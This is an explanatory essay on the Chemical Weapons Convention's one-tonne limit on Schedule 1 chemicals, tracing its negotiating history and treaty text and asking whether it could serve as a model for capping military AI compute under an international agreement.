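# The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne limit as a model for capping military AI compute

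## The treaty, its exemption for protective work, and the question about military computing

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they own. It opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed the use of chemical weapons but left states free to possess them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*, the Convention prohibits members from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, from making military preparations to use them, and from helping anyone else do any of these things.

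Nearly every state has joined the treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers it from The Hague, has 193 member states. Israel has signed but not ratified the treaty, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

### What the OPCW does

Members send the OPCW written declarations of their weapons, their former weapons plants and the relevant parts of their chemical industry, and OPCW inspectors check these declarations on site. For most of the treaty's life, the largest job was destruction. By August 2025 members had destroyed all 72,304 tons of their declared chemical weapons, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. The United States, the last declared possessor, finished in July 2023. Fourteen states had declared a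 total of 97 production facilities; they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful work. The remaining job is mostly to make sure that nobody starts again, which inspectors do by visiting chemical plants. They had made 4,891 industry inspections by August 2025.

Almost all of this is routine inspection, a planned visit that implies no suspicion. Inspectors go to a site the state has declared and confirm that the declaration is accurate and the activity lawful. The treaty also provides for challenge inspections, in which any member that suspects another may demand a short-notice inspection of any place on the other's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse. Only the OPCW's Executive Council, its governing committee of member states, can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority. As of October 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, though the OPCW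 runs practice exercises.

### How the treaty sorts chemicals

Many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses, so the treaty defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than by a list of substances. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the treaty does not prohibit and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as burning a toxic rocket fuel; and law enforcement.

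The clause about types and quantities is important because inspectors cannot see a laboratory's intentions. It lets them look at how much of a chemical the laboratory has and ask whether mask testing could possibly need that much.

The treaty ranks chemicals in three lists, called schedules, to guide where inspectors go. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out the criteria. A Schedule 1 chemical typically has little or no permitted use and has already been a weapon, closely resembles one, or is an ingredient in the last step of making one. Examples include sarin, VX and mustard agent. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a "significant" rather than a "high" risk, and industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals have served as weapons or could help to make them, but industry may make them in bulk. One example is phosgene, a gas used in the First World War that plastics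 manufacturers still use.

The ranking affects how much of a chemical a site may handle before the treaty's requirements apply. The thresholds below come from *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, which the UK's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) writes for British firms.

| Schedule | Risk to the treaty | Legitimate use | Annual amount that triggers a site declaration | Annual amount that opens a site to routine inspection |
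| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | High | Little or none | Separate, stricter rules | Separate, stricter rules |
| 2 | Significant | Some, on a modest scale | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| 3 | Lower | Often large-scale industry | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The schedules only guide verification. The annex states that they do not define chemical weapons, so a state that filled shells with an unlisted poison would still break the treaty.

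The treaty also allows states to make or hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It excludes the industrial, agricultural and other military uses that it permits for other chemicals. Of the four permitted purposes, only protection directly concerns armed forces.

### Why states without chemical weapons still make agent

Article II defines protective purposes as those "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. In practice this means developing and testing masks, suits, detectors, antidotes and decontamination methods, and training people to use them.

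Canada is a useful case because it publishes an outside review of this work every year. It campaigns for a worldwide ban, has a policy of keeping only a defensive capability, and makes chemical warfare agents at a military research centre in Suffield, Alberta. A panel of three scientists, the Biological and Chemical Defence Review Committee, checks that the programme is defensive. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) explains that as long as some state or terrorist group might use these weapons, the government owes its soldiers the equipment and training to survive them, on operations abroad and in emergencies at home.

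Protective work requires real chemical agents, although harmless substitutes serve for many purposes. Testing a filter against a substitute shows only that it stops the substitute, and an antidote has to work against the poison itself. Graham Pearson, who then ran the British defence laboratory at Porton Down, gave Parliament this explanation in a letter printed in Hansard (1993), three weeks after the treaty opened for signature. The laboratory's job was to give British forces effective protection, and to know whether a measure was effective, staff had to test it against the range of agents an enemy might use. Pearson also described where the laboratory got its agents, which bears on how large a stock such work requires. Staff made most of the agent as they needed it, took some from old stocks made at Nancekuke, a former British production site, and occasionally bought a compound from outside.

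According to *The Truth About Porton Down*, by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which now runs the site, Britain ended its own chemical weapons programme in the 1950s and has since made "very small quantities" of agent to develop medical countermeasures and test systems. These countermeasures include tablets that soldiers take before possible exposure to nerve agent and an injector for people already showing symptoms.

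Training also uses agent. Suffield normally hosts a yearly exercise in which troops from NATO countries practise with live agent, and a separate one for Canada's police-led national response team. Fire-safety building work planned for the 2027 financial year could close laboratories for a year or more, and the BCDRC fears that the people who synthesise and handle agent would lose skills that are hard to rebuild and have more accidents as a result.

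A state therefore wants people who can keep making agent safely, a few grams or kilograms at a time, as well as a sealed reserve. That is reasonable, but it makes the exemption awkward, because chemists who make nerve agent to improve masks also stay in practice at making it. A protective programme differs from the beginnings of an offensive one largely in its scale and in whether outsiders can inspect it. Canada's panel found no evidence of anything but defensive work. However, the defence department funds the panel, and a few days of visits a year could miss things, so its report is better evidence of why states want agent than of what every state does with it. OPCW inspectors also visited the Suffield facility from 16 to 20 September 2024, and the committee noted, after reading their report, that they raised no issues of concern.

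Pearson and Dstl both refer to "small" quantities without giving a number, but the treaty sets specific limits. A member state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year, for all four permitted purposes combined. It must make them mainly at one declared site, called the single small-scale facility, where the size of reaction vessels is limited and the OPCW carries out inspections.

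A tonne is small compared with the arsenals that states have destroyed. The smallest known stockpile in the Arms Control Association's list is Albania's, at 16 tonnes of mustard agent, and the largest is Russia's, at 40,000 tonnes. But a tonne seems like a lot for a laboratory that makes agent as it needs it.

### Counting computing power

The one-tonne limit interests people who think about international agreements on artificial intelligence because such agreements face a similar problem. If states agreed to limit or monitor the development of advanced AI, their armed forces would still want computing power for their own purposes. One possible answer is to give each state a fixed allowance for military computing.

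The limit would apply to compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. It can be measured in two units. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and the amount of computation used to train a model is usually given in total FLOP. An H100-equivalent is a unit of hardware capacity equal to the peak arithmetic rate of one H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. A chip with twice that peak rate counts as two H100-equivalents.

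The units are linked by time. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision common in training. Real workloads reach only part of the peak; suppose 40 per cent. A thousand such chips then perform

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP per day.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take a thousand chips about 290 days and ten thousand chips about 29 days. A cap on the number of chips therefore limits how fast a state can compute, but not how much it can compute over time. Chemical agent is different because testing uses it up.

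### Why agreements would count chips

Governments would most like to check what an AI system can do and what its owner is doing with it, but this is hard even for the developer. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, judges current methods for reading the inner workings of models inadequate for proving anything about them to another party. It identifies compute as one of the most promising things to verify instead.

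The case rests largely on chips being physical objects. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost and without leaving a trace, but a large training run needs a data centre full of hardware that takes up space and draws power. Suppliers can withhold chips, which gives an agreement some means of enforcement as well as detection. Chips can also be counted, and their speed, memory and connections measured, though an H100-equivalent captures only the speed. Few companies make or own the most advanced AI chips, and the board estimates that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of them. Demand for them has been rising steeply, with the computation used to train frontier models doubling about every six months over a decade.

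Checking would still be difficult. Smugglers can divert chips before they reach a monitored building, and a developer can rent capacity in a country with looser rules. The board also reports that its experts disagree widely about building verification into the chips themselves. Some expect a working system at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it impossible between rival states. Simpler devices, such as tamper-detecting meters for a chip's power use and its traffic with other chips, could be ready sooner, but they would not reveal what the chip was computing.

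Armed forces have good reason to dislike even the simple version. The board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", which is most acute where basic facts like the location or capacity of computing equipment would reveal something strategically sensitive. It presents this as a source of resistance to verification in general, but the same concern applies to military computing. An enemy could use the address of a data centre that processes intelligence to target it, and could use the number of chips inside to estimate roughly how much surveillance, code-breaking or weapons design a state can do. An inspector with access to the machines might learn more than that, or plant something in them.

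Technology may reduce the problem. The board mentions confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result, and neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. It also warns that today's confidential computing would probably not withstand every state's capabilities, and other states are the adversaries a defence ministry worries about. A state with this concern could ask for a cruder arrangement that keeps some of its chips out of the inspection system altogether. Excluded military compute here means AI chips that a state keeps for military use outside routine inspection, and a compute quota is a fixed national ceiling on them.

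### Two kinds of exemption

The one-tonne limit and a military compute quota would both give every state a fixed amount of something dangerous for military needs. But "exempt" means something different in each rule, so the limit is not a ready precedent for the quota.

An exemption from a prohibition makes lawful what a rule otherwise forbids, but it can still allow inspection. A hospital pharmacy may hold morphine that would be illegal to keep at home, and an inspector may still count its stock. An exemption from inspection blocks such checks without making forbidden items lawful. For example, customs officers may not open a diplomatic bag, but any contraband inside is still illegal.

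The chemical rule is an exemption from a prohibition. A state may make nerve agent to test masks, but in return it must declare the facility and admit OPCW inspectors, as Canada did in 2024. The treaty relaxes its rules for laboratories that make under 100 grams a year, but DESNZ's guidance limits this to research, medical and pharmaceutical work and expressly excludes protective work, which is the closest to the armed forces. The treaty puts no military site wholly out of reach, since a challenge inspection can take place anywhere.

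Excluding military compute from an AI agreement would exempt it from inspection. Most military computing would probably break no rule in the agreement, so it would not need an exemption to be allowed. The state would gain privacy, which would also cover a forbidden training run if the state ran one on the excluded chips. At Suffield, an inspector can compare the stock of chemical agent with the declared amount. With excluded chips, the other parties would have to confirm that a state had excluded no more than its quota without going in to count.

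## 1976 to 1992: how negotiators settled on one tonne and one facility

The one-tonne limit came out of negotiations that the United States and the Soviet Union began in the 1970s. The two countries owned nearly all the world's chemical weapons. In *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* (2000), Kenyon uses official statements to put the Soviet stock at the end of the Cold War at 40,000 agent tonnes and the American stock at 29,000. An agent tonne is a tonne of the chemical itself, excluding its shell or container.

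Chemical weapons had been on the agenda of a disarmament conference in Geneva since 1968. Between 1972 and 1978, delegations submitted about 60 working papers on the subject, but the conference set up no formal group to negotiate a ban. The main obstacle was inspection. Western states wanted foreign inspectors to visit sites, the Soviet Union and its allies rejected this, and the neutral states proposed a system based on declarations. Most of the conference's treaties had begun as joint American and Soviet drafts, so an agreement between those two countries would have had a lot of influence. They later told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament that they had been negotiating towards one since August 1976.

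### A ceiling before inspection

In July 1977, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that round of talks, the American representative Adrian Fisher asked for on-site checks that states had destroyed their stockpiles, investigations of suspected violations, and monitoring of the production and use of "super-toxic" chemicals for peaceful purposes. Super-toxic chemicals were the most poisonous agents, including nerve agents and mustard, and Schedule 1 of the final treaty includes many of them.

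The Soviet representative, Viktor Likhatchev, wanted states to police themselves. They could exchange information, consult each other about doubts and take complaints to the UN Security Council. He argued that joining the treaty was enough of a guarantee that a state would comply, and that controls should not expose military or commercial secrets. Fisher answered that international control would act as a check on national control, because each side needed to be able to satisfy itself that the other was complying.

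In April 1978, well before the two sides settled this argument, the Soviet delegation agreed in principle to limit the quantities of super-toxic chemicals that a state could keep for protective purposes, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1978). The American delegation had presented detailed views on those quantities during the same round, though its summary to Washington contains no number. The American delegation saw little progress on inspection. Likhatchev still said that a state could refuse an inspection without weakening the treaty if it gave a convincing explanation.

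The ceiling was understandably easier to agree on. A state reveals nothing by promising to keep its stock small, and it gives up little if nobody can come and weigh the stock. It was harder to get states to show each other anything about their protective work. At the end of another round a year later, Fisher complained that the Soviet side kept rejecting an exchange of information on military protection against chemical warfare (State Department, *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, 1979). By January 1980, US officials planned to accept a scaled-down version of a Soviet proposal on declaring past transfers in return for that exchange (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*).

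Protective work is sensitive because someone who knows which agents a laboratory tests its masks against can guess which ones the masks might not stop. Even a purely defensive programme has secrets to keep, so a state's reluctance to open it is weak evidence that it is hiding weapons.

The two governments reported jointly to the Geneva conference, by then called the Committee on Disarmament. Their first report was a letter of 7 August 1979 (CD/48; Committee on Disarmament, 1979), and their second was CD/112, in the summer of 1980. Washington wanted to review the second report before the conference saw it, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*. The talks ended that July without a joint treaty, but both sides had accepted a set of provisions that later went into the Convention. Kenyon counts the single small-scale facility among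 them, along with declarations, controls on precursors (the ingredients of agents), a ten-year period for destroying stocks, and challenge inspections that a state could still refuse.

### Why one facility

The two sides' aims largely explain the choice of a single facility. The United States wanted foreigners to monitor agent production, and the Soviet Union wanted to keep foreigners away from military secrets. If a state makes all its agent for protective work in one building, inspectors need to enter only that building, and the state can keep its other secrets elsewhere.

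Limiting production to one site also makes violations easier to recognise. If a state could make nerve agent at any laboratory with a defensive purpose, an inspector who found some at an unexpected place would have to argue about what it was for. Under a single-facility rule, making it anywhere else is a breach, whatever the stated purpose.

Finally, inspectors can check the size of a plant more reliably than the size of a stock. A stock can grow or disappear between visits, but replacing small vessels with large ones takes construction work. A cap on the plant's capacity also limits how fast a state could build up an illegal reserve there.

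Under the rule, a fire or a long repair at the one site stops the whole supply. Canada faces a similar problem with the planned building work at Suffield. The rule alone also cannot prevent a state from keeping a second facility secret, which is why negotiators kept arguing about challenge inspections through the 1980s.

In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted systematic international inspection of the single facility, which Likhatchev's idea of self-policing had ruled out five years earlier. It did so in its "Basic provisions" for a convention, which it sent to the UN with its *Letter dated 16 June 1982 from the Minister for Foreign Affairs* (1982). The Soviet delegation submitted the provisions in Geneva as CD/294 on 21 July, a date given in CBW Events' archive list *USSR and negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In February 1984 the Soviet Union also agreed that inspectors could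 stay permanently at the plants where states destroyed their stocks.

### The American paper of February 1983

The most detailed early version of the limit is in CD/343, a paper of 10 February 1983 in which the United States (1983) described the treaty it wanted. The United States presented the paper's contents as its current views, which might change.

Like the final treaty, the paper starts from the principle that a state could keep toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. The United States proposed no numerical limit for most of them.

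The proposal set a numerical limit only for protective purposes. The total amount of super-toxic lethal chemicals and their key precursors that a state held for protective work should be "as low as possible" and should not exceed one tonne. A state that needed five kilograms was therefore supposed to hold about five kilograms, and a state holding 900 kilograms could still have trouble justifying that amount even though it was under the limit.

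The total covered what a state held at any one time and what it produced, diverted from its weapons stocks or acquired in some other way. Including diversion mattered in 1983 because the states most likely to do protective research also had arsenals. Otherwise, a state could have moved part of its arsenal into a laboratory store, called it test material, and counted only what its chemists made afterwards. Porton Down was still taking test agent from old stocks in 1993.

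Counting key precursors closed another gap. Binary weapons carried two less toxic ingredients that formed the agent only after firing, so a state could have stored large quantities of the ingredients while staying under a ceiling on finished agent.

The wording limits holdings "at any one time" but gives no period for production. On a literal reading, a state could never make more than one tonne in total, even if it used up its agent in tests. The drafters probably did not mean this, since they wanted protective work to continue for as long as the threat did. The final treaty avoids the problem by setting a separate limit on what a state may acquire in a year.

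The proposal also limited trade. States could transfer agent acquired for protective purposes only to other members, with advance notice, and at most 100 grams in any 12 months. At that rate a country would need ten thousand years to import a tonne, so the ceiling mattered mainly to countries that made their own agent.

### How the United States proposed to check it

CD/343 would have required any state that made super-toxic chemicals for protective purposes to do so at "a single specialized facility", whose capacity negotiators had yet to set. The state would declare the plant's location and capacity within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for that state. Every year, it would also declare all toxic chemicals that were useful for weapons but devoted to protection.

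Inspectors would visit the facility for as long as the state kept it for this purpose. How often they visited was negotiable, but the visits were compulsory, because each state would agree to them in advance by joining the treaty. The paper proposed a weaker arrangement for suspicions about other sites. A state would have a "stringent obligation" to admit inspectors if an international panel asked, and if it refused, the case would go to the Security Council. The inspection body would not decide whether a state had broken the treaty.

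The paper also required states to demolish the plants where they had made chemical weapons. It defined these plants as any building or equipment used to make chemicals "primarily useful for chemical weapons" after a date still to be set. A laboratory that makes nerve agent to test masks seems to fit that definition. The small facility was therefore an exception to both the duty to demolish production plants and the ban on holding agent, which is another reason to limit each country to one.

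Small undeclared quantities could also come from old weapons that a state had lost track of. The United States noted that people sometimes find such weapons, and that a rule for them should not create an opportunity for evasion. A state would have 30 days to report a find and explain why nobody had known about it, and would then have to destroy the weapons under inspection. Simply announcing a discovery would therefore not be enough to excuse a hidden reserve.

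### No recorded reason for one tonne

In CD/343, the United States stated the one-tonne figure in a single sentence, with no reason for choosing it and no estimate of how much agent a defence laboratory uses. The State Department's summaries of the earlier talks do not explain the figure either. It may well be older than the paper, since the American delegation had already presented detailed views on quantities in early 1978. Any written justification is probably in that presentation.

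Negotiators may have chosen one tonne because it is a round number. They may also have had a particular container in mind, since the bulk containers in which armies stored chemical agent until the 1980s typically held one tonne, according to Kenyon, but nothing in the documents confirms this. Most likely, they wanted a limit well above what any laboratory would hold and well below what an army would need for a campaign, and one tonne met both conditions.

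The full allowance of one tonne is about 0.0014 per cent of the 72,304 tonnes that members of the Convention eventually declared, and one part in 29,000 of the American stockpile at the end of the Cold War. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors destroyed 690 tonnes of chemical agent in Iraq, a much smaller military power. If all 193 of today's members held their full tonne, their combined stock would be a little over a quarter of the amount destroyed in Iraq.

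This gap made the exact number less important. Negotiators could have chosen 500 kilograms or three tonnes and still set the limit far below the size of an arsenal. The gap does not show that a tonne is harmless or that laboratories need that much. The 1983 paper dealt with need separately, with its instruction to keep quantities as low as possible.

Negotiators would find it much harder to set a compute quota by rough judgment without a similar gap between the amount of computing that armed forces want for ordinary work and the amount that an AI agreement is meant to control.

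### How the limit came to cover medicine and research

In March 1984 the UN Secretary-General confirmed that mustard and nerve agent had killed people in the war between Iran and Iraq, and the Geneva negotiations became more urgent. The next month George H. W. Bush, then the American vice-president, presented a complete draft treaty, CD/500. Kenyon finds many elements of the final Convention in it, above all challenge inspections at short notice. In the draft, these inspections applied only to places that a government owned or controlled, which would have included a hidden military laboratory but not a private chemical company. Moscow's public reaction was hostile. The CBW Events archive list includes a news report from 27 April headlined "Moscow says US draft a set back".

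Negotiators worked on a joint document, the rolling text, rather than simply adopting the American draft. They had started it at the end of 1983 and revised it repeatedly until 1992. It included passages that everyone accepted and questions still in dispute.

Between the American paper of 1983 and the final text of 1992, negotiators extended the ceiling from protective purposes to all four purposes for which the treaty permits Schedule 1 chemicals. They probably did so because the structure of the draft had changed. The 1983 paper sorted chemicals by how poisonous they were and applied the ceiling to one purpose. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the draft had changed by the end of 1989. Its rules on non-production then followed three lists of chemicals, with the strictest rules for Schedule 1.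 Once the rules depended on which chemical a laboratory had, it was natural for the ceiling to depend on that too.

The wider ceiling is stricter, because medical and research stocks now use up part of the same tonne. It is also easier to apply, because with one total for all permitted purposes, inspectors can add up the quantities without first deciding which purpose each stock serves. For example, a military hospital that holds nerve agent to develop an antidote is doing work that is both medical and protective. Under the 1983 wording, a state could have called this work medical and kept the agent outside the ceiling.

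### Production outside the facility

The change created a problem for the single-facility rule. In 1983 the rule applied only to production for protective purposes, which a defence ministry can easily concentrate at one site, but research and medical work is spread across more sites. Schedule 1 includes nitrogen mustards, which doctors have used against cancer, and saxitoxin, a natural poison that food laboratories need in order to test shellfish for contamination. If a state could make these chemicals only at its single facility, hospitals and universities might have to get them from the military.

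Production outside the facility became a separate subject in the negotiations. Bernauer's section on it is several times as long as the section on the facility.

The case for allowing laboratories to make warfare agents outside the protective facility was that the quantities were tiny, such as a few grams for an experiment, and the purposes clearly peaceful. Paperwork and inspections could cost more than the research. Moving the work into the protective facility would also achieve little, and it would give more people experience with warfare agents.

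The argument against allowing more sites was that the main advantage of a single facility would be weakened. With only one, inspectors could treat any agent found elsewhere as proof of a violation. With more, they would have to check whether the site had permission, how much agent it had made and why. Small amounts from many laboratories could also add up unnoticed unless someone counted them together.

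The final treaty limits the quantity at each outside site, which addresses part of this objection, and sets a national total, which addresses the worry about many small amounts.

### France's security stocks

While negotiators were working out these small allowances, France asked for a much larger one. On 11 June 1987 it submitted CD/757, *Working paper on the maintenance of security balance among all the parties*, which proposed letting states keep some usable chemical weapons during the ten years in which the large powers would be destroying theirs.

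Pierre Morel, the French ambassador, defended the idea in a speech on 17 March 1988, printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Forty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1988). Destroying the stockpiles would take years. If the treaty froze every country's position on the day it took effect, a country with a large stockpile would keep most of it for much of that time, while a country without one could not legally acquire chemical weapons. In Europe, Morel said, one country would then have "a virtual chemical monopoly". That was nearly true already, but other European states were still free to respond, and the treaty would take away that freedom before it removed the threat.

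France therefore proposed that a state could have a "minimum security stock" and a production unit, both within narrow limits, until the eighth year, when the large stockpiles would be almost gone. The production unit would be under international control from the day the treaty took effect. Morel did not specify a tonnage for the stock when making this case.

Other negotiators had instead suggested that the states with large stockpiles reduce them to a common level before destroying the rest. Morel found this interesting but incomplete, because it helped only near the end of the period and did not deal with countries that stayed outside the treaty until the eighth year.

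Critics told France that it was encouraging the spread of chemical weapons. The objection is serious, because a treaty meant to abolish these weapons would have allowed countries that had none to start making them. A state that had trained people and built a plant would also have been likely to find reasons to keep both in the eighth year.

Morel replied that ignoring the security problem would give countries that wanted chemical weapons an excellent excuse to stay out. Under the French plan they would have to declare what they were doing and accept permanent inspection. This argument assumes that states would prefer an inspected stock to a secret one. A government with a secret programme and little fear of discovery would have had no reason to switch.

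The Conference on Disarmament (1988) accepted the principle behind the French concern. The first requirement in its guidelines for the order of destruction, corrected and reissued in April 1988, was undiminished security for all states throughout the process. But states could meet that requirement without new weapons, for example by making those with the largest stockpiles destroy more at the start. France gave up its own solution that September, when President François Mitterrand told the UN General Assembly that France would exclude any production of chemical weapons once the convention was in force.

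The French proposal is in some ways closer to a military compute quota than the one-tonne limit is. A laboratory uses its tonne to test masks and antidotes, whereas a security stock would have been a military capability that a state kept because it did not trust its rivals. Armed forces would want excluded compute for intelligence, planning or weapons, and for much the same reason. But France offered to put its production unit under international control, while states would keep excluded compute outside routine inspection.

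### The American two per cent

The United States made a similar request in 1989. On 25 September George H. W. Bush, by then president, told the UN General Assembly that the United States would destroy 98 per cent of its chemical weapons in the first eight years of a treaty if the Soviet Union joined. It would destroy the remaining two per cent within ten years, but only once every country able to build chemical weapons had joined.

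Two per cent of 29,000 agent tonnes is 580 tonnes, though the American government usually gave the figure as 500. That is 500 times the one-tonne allowance for protective work and not far below the 690 tonnes that inspectors later destroyed in Iraq. Unlike that allowance, the reserve was for retaliating against a country that stayed outside the treaty. The United States also hoped that such countries would join sooner if full American disarmament depended on their joining.

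The Soviet Union accepted a version of this plan. In June 1990 the two countries signed an agreement to stop making chemical weapons and to reduce their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. If the global treaty came into force, each would cut its stocks to 500 tonnes by the treaty's eighth year. A special conference would then decide whether enough countries had joined for the two to destroy the rest. The United States (1990) sent the text to the Geneva conference on 12 June.

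Unlike the one-tonne limit, the plan treated states unequally. A country that had never owned chemical weapons would have had to renounce them immediately, while the two largest owners kept several hundred tonnes each and waited to see who else joined. A single country's refusal to join could also have given the United States a reason to keep its reserve indefinitely. And governments that disliked the arrangement could have stayed out in protest, making the condition for full destruction harder to meet.

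On 13 May 1991, a few months after the Gulf War, President Bush dropped the US demand to keep some chemical weapons until every capable state had joined the treaty. He committed the United States to destroying its entire stockpile within ten years of the treaty's entry into force and to giving up the right to use chemical weapons, even in retaliation. The Convention that the Geneva conference completed in 1992 allowed no reserve for deterrence. It kept the allowance of one tonne for protective and other permitted work, on the same terms for every member.

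## 1993: what the treaty text allows

The allowance that negotiators agreed on is in Part VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex). The first twelve paragraphs of Part VI cover how much of the chemicals a state may have, where it may make them and which countries it may trade them with.

Under paragraph 1, a member may not produce, acquire, keep or use Schedule 1 chemicals outside the territory of member states, so it cannot get around the limit by storing a second tonne in a country that has not joined.

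### Four tests

Under paragraph 2, a member may have Schedule 1 chemicals only if it passes all four of these tests:

1. It applies the chemicals to research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
2. It keeps their types and quantities "strictly limited to those which can be justified for such purposes".
3. The aggregate amount for such purposes is never more than one tonne at any given time.
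4. The aggregate amount it acquires for such purposes in any year, through production, withdrawal from chemical weapons stocks and transfer, is no more than one tonne.

The purpose test has no minimum quantity. A factory that used a few grams of a Schedule 1 chemical as an industrial ingredient would fail it.

The justification test applies separately to types and quantities. A hospital that studies cancer treatment could justify having nitrogen mustard but not sarin. As in the American paper of 1983, a state that needs less than a tonne may not hold the full tonne. But paragraph 2 contains no formula for calculating need, and a state that plans more experiments can justify more agent. The numerical limits are useful because they still apply when governments disagree about how much testing is reasonable.

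Because both numerical limits cover all four purposes together, a state with 600 kilograms for protective work, 250 for research and 150 for medicine and pharmaceuticals has used its whole tonne. The limits are also set by weight, regardless of toxicity, so a kilogram of a listed precursor uses as much of the allowance as a kilogram of nerve agent.

The treaty's members can change which chemicals count towards the one-tonne limit without changing the limit itself. In 2019 they added chemicals to Schedule 1 for the first time since 1997, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter Rautenbach and Kumar wrote for the OPCW. A state that already held any of those chemicals then had to fit them under the same limit.

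### Two invented ledgers

The third test is a holding limit, and the fourth is an annual limit. A state's stock at any moment is

opening stock + amount acquired − amount used up, destroyed or sent abroad.

The holding limit applies to this running balance, while the annual limit applies only to the amount acquired in a year, whatever happens to it afterwards. Each of the two hypothetical states below breaks one limit and complies with the other.

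| | State A | State B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 700 kg | 0 kg |
| First acquisition | 400 kg | 600 kg |
| Amount then used up | 0 kg | 600 kg |
| Second acquisition | None | 500 kg |
| Largest stock during the year | 1,100 kg | 600 kg |
| Total acquired during the year | 400 kg | 1,100 kg |
| Holding limit of 1,000 kg | Broken | Respected |
| Annual limit of 1,000 kg | Respected | Broken |

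State A could have complied by using 100 kilograms before acquiring the 400, which would have kept its peak stock at exactly one tonne. Reordering would not have helped State B, because using up the agent reduced its stock but not the amount it had acquired that year. Exporting the agent would not have helped either, for the same reason.

If the treaty had only an annual limit, a state could acquire a tonne every year, use none of it and have ten tonnes after a decade. A limit on holdings alone would let a state run its plant all year, as long as it kept emptying the store. It could claim that it had used the missing agent in tests, and inspectors could not check that claim by weighing what was gone. Together, the two limits restrict how much a state can claim to have used. It can start the year with at most a tonne and acquire at most another, so it cannot honestly report using more than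 two tonnes in a year.

The limits are easy to confuse. Rautenbach and Kumar, summarising the rules on transfers, merge the limits into a single ceiling on the amount "given or acquired at any given time". State B would comply with that ceiling.

Paragraph 2 does not specify whether a "year" means a calendar year or any period of twelve months. Britain's yearly declarations to the OPCW follow the calendar year. If the annual limit does too, a state could acquire a tonne in December, use it up and acquire another in January without breaking either limit, though it would still have to justify needing two tonnes in two months.

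The word "used" also needs a definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which regulates civilian chemical work for the US Commerce Department, defines consumption as converting one chemical into another through a reaction. A company must account for any unreacted chemical, either as waste or as material it will reuse. Under this definition, the end of an experiment does not by itself remove leftover agent from the accounts.

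### Limits on the plant

Under paragraph 8, the state itself approves its single small-scale facility. Paragraph 9 limits the equipment there:

- No reaction vessel may be larger than 100 litres.
- All the vessels larger than 5 litres may have a combined volume of at most 500 litres.
- The production lines may not be set up for continuous operation.

A facility could therefore have five vessels of 100 litres or ten of 50. Vessels of 5 litres or less do not count towards the total, so the facility can have any amount of ordinary laboratory glassware.

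The ban on continuous operation makes the volume limits meaningful. In batch production, workers fill a vessel, let the reaction finish and empty it before starting again, so

annual output = amount per batch × number of batches per year.

Small vessels keep the amount per batch low. In a continuous process, however, ingredients flow in and product flows out without a break, so even a small vessel can produce a great deal over a year, and an inspector can tell little about its output from its volume.

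The limits on vessels rule out a plant that could far exceed the annual limit of one tonne. Without them, a state could build a plant able to make a tonne in a week, run it for one week a year, declare the tonne and obey the annual limit. If the state later decided to break the treaty, the same plant could make 52 tonnes in a year, more than three times Albania's former stockpile.

Even with these limits, a state might exceed one tonne if staff ran the permitted vessels often enough, so inspectors still need to check quantities.

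A limit on AI chips would be more like the treaty's limit on reaction vessels than its one-tonne limit on chemical agent, because it would also restrict how fast work can be done rather than the total amount.

### Production elsewhere

Paragraphs 10 to 12 allow some production outside the single facility, which negotiators had argued over at length. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets these limits for each kind of site:

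| Site | Permitted purposes | Annual production limit | Number of sites | Declared and open to routine inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single small-scale facility | All four | The national tonne | One | Yes |
| Other protective facility | Protective | 10 kg | One | Yes |
| Larger research or medical facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg per facility | No fixed number | Yes |
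| Small laboratory | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g per facility | No fixed number | No |

The treaty's tightest rules on location apply to protective work. A state may make agent for this purpose at no more than two sites, and the second may make only 10 kilograms, one per cent of the national one-tonne limit.

The treaty limits vessel size only at the single facility. At the other sites it relies on production limits, which are low enough that equipment size matters less. A hundred research or medical facilities making 10 kilograms each would reach the national one-tonne limit.

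States seem to make little use of the 10-kilogram exceptions. According to the OPCW (2025), 24 of the 193 member states had a total of 28 declarable Schedule 1 facilities at the end of 2024. If each of those 24 states has one main facility, that leaves only four others.

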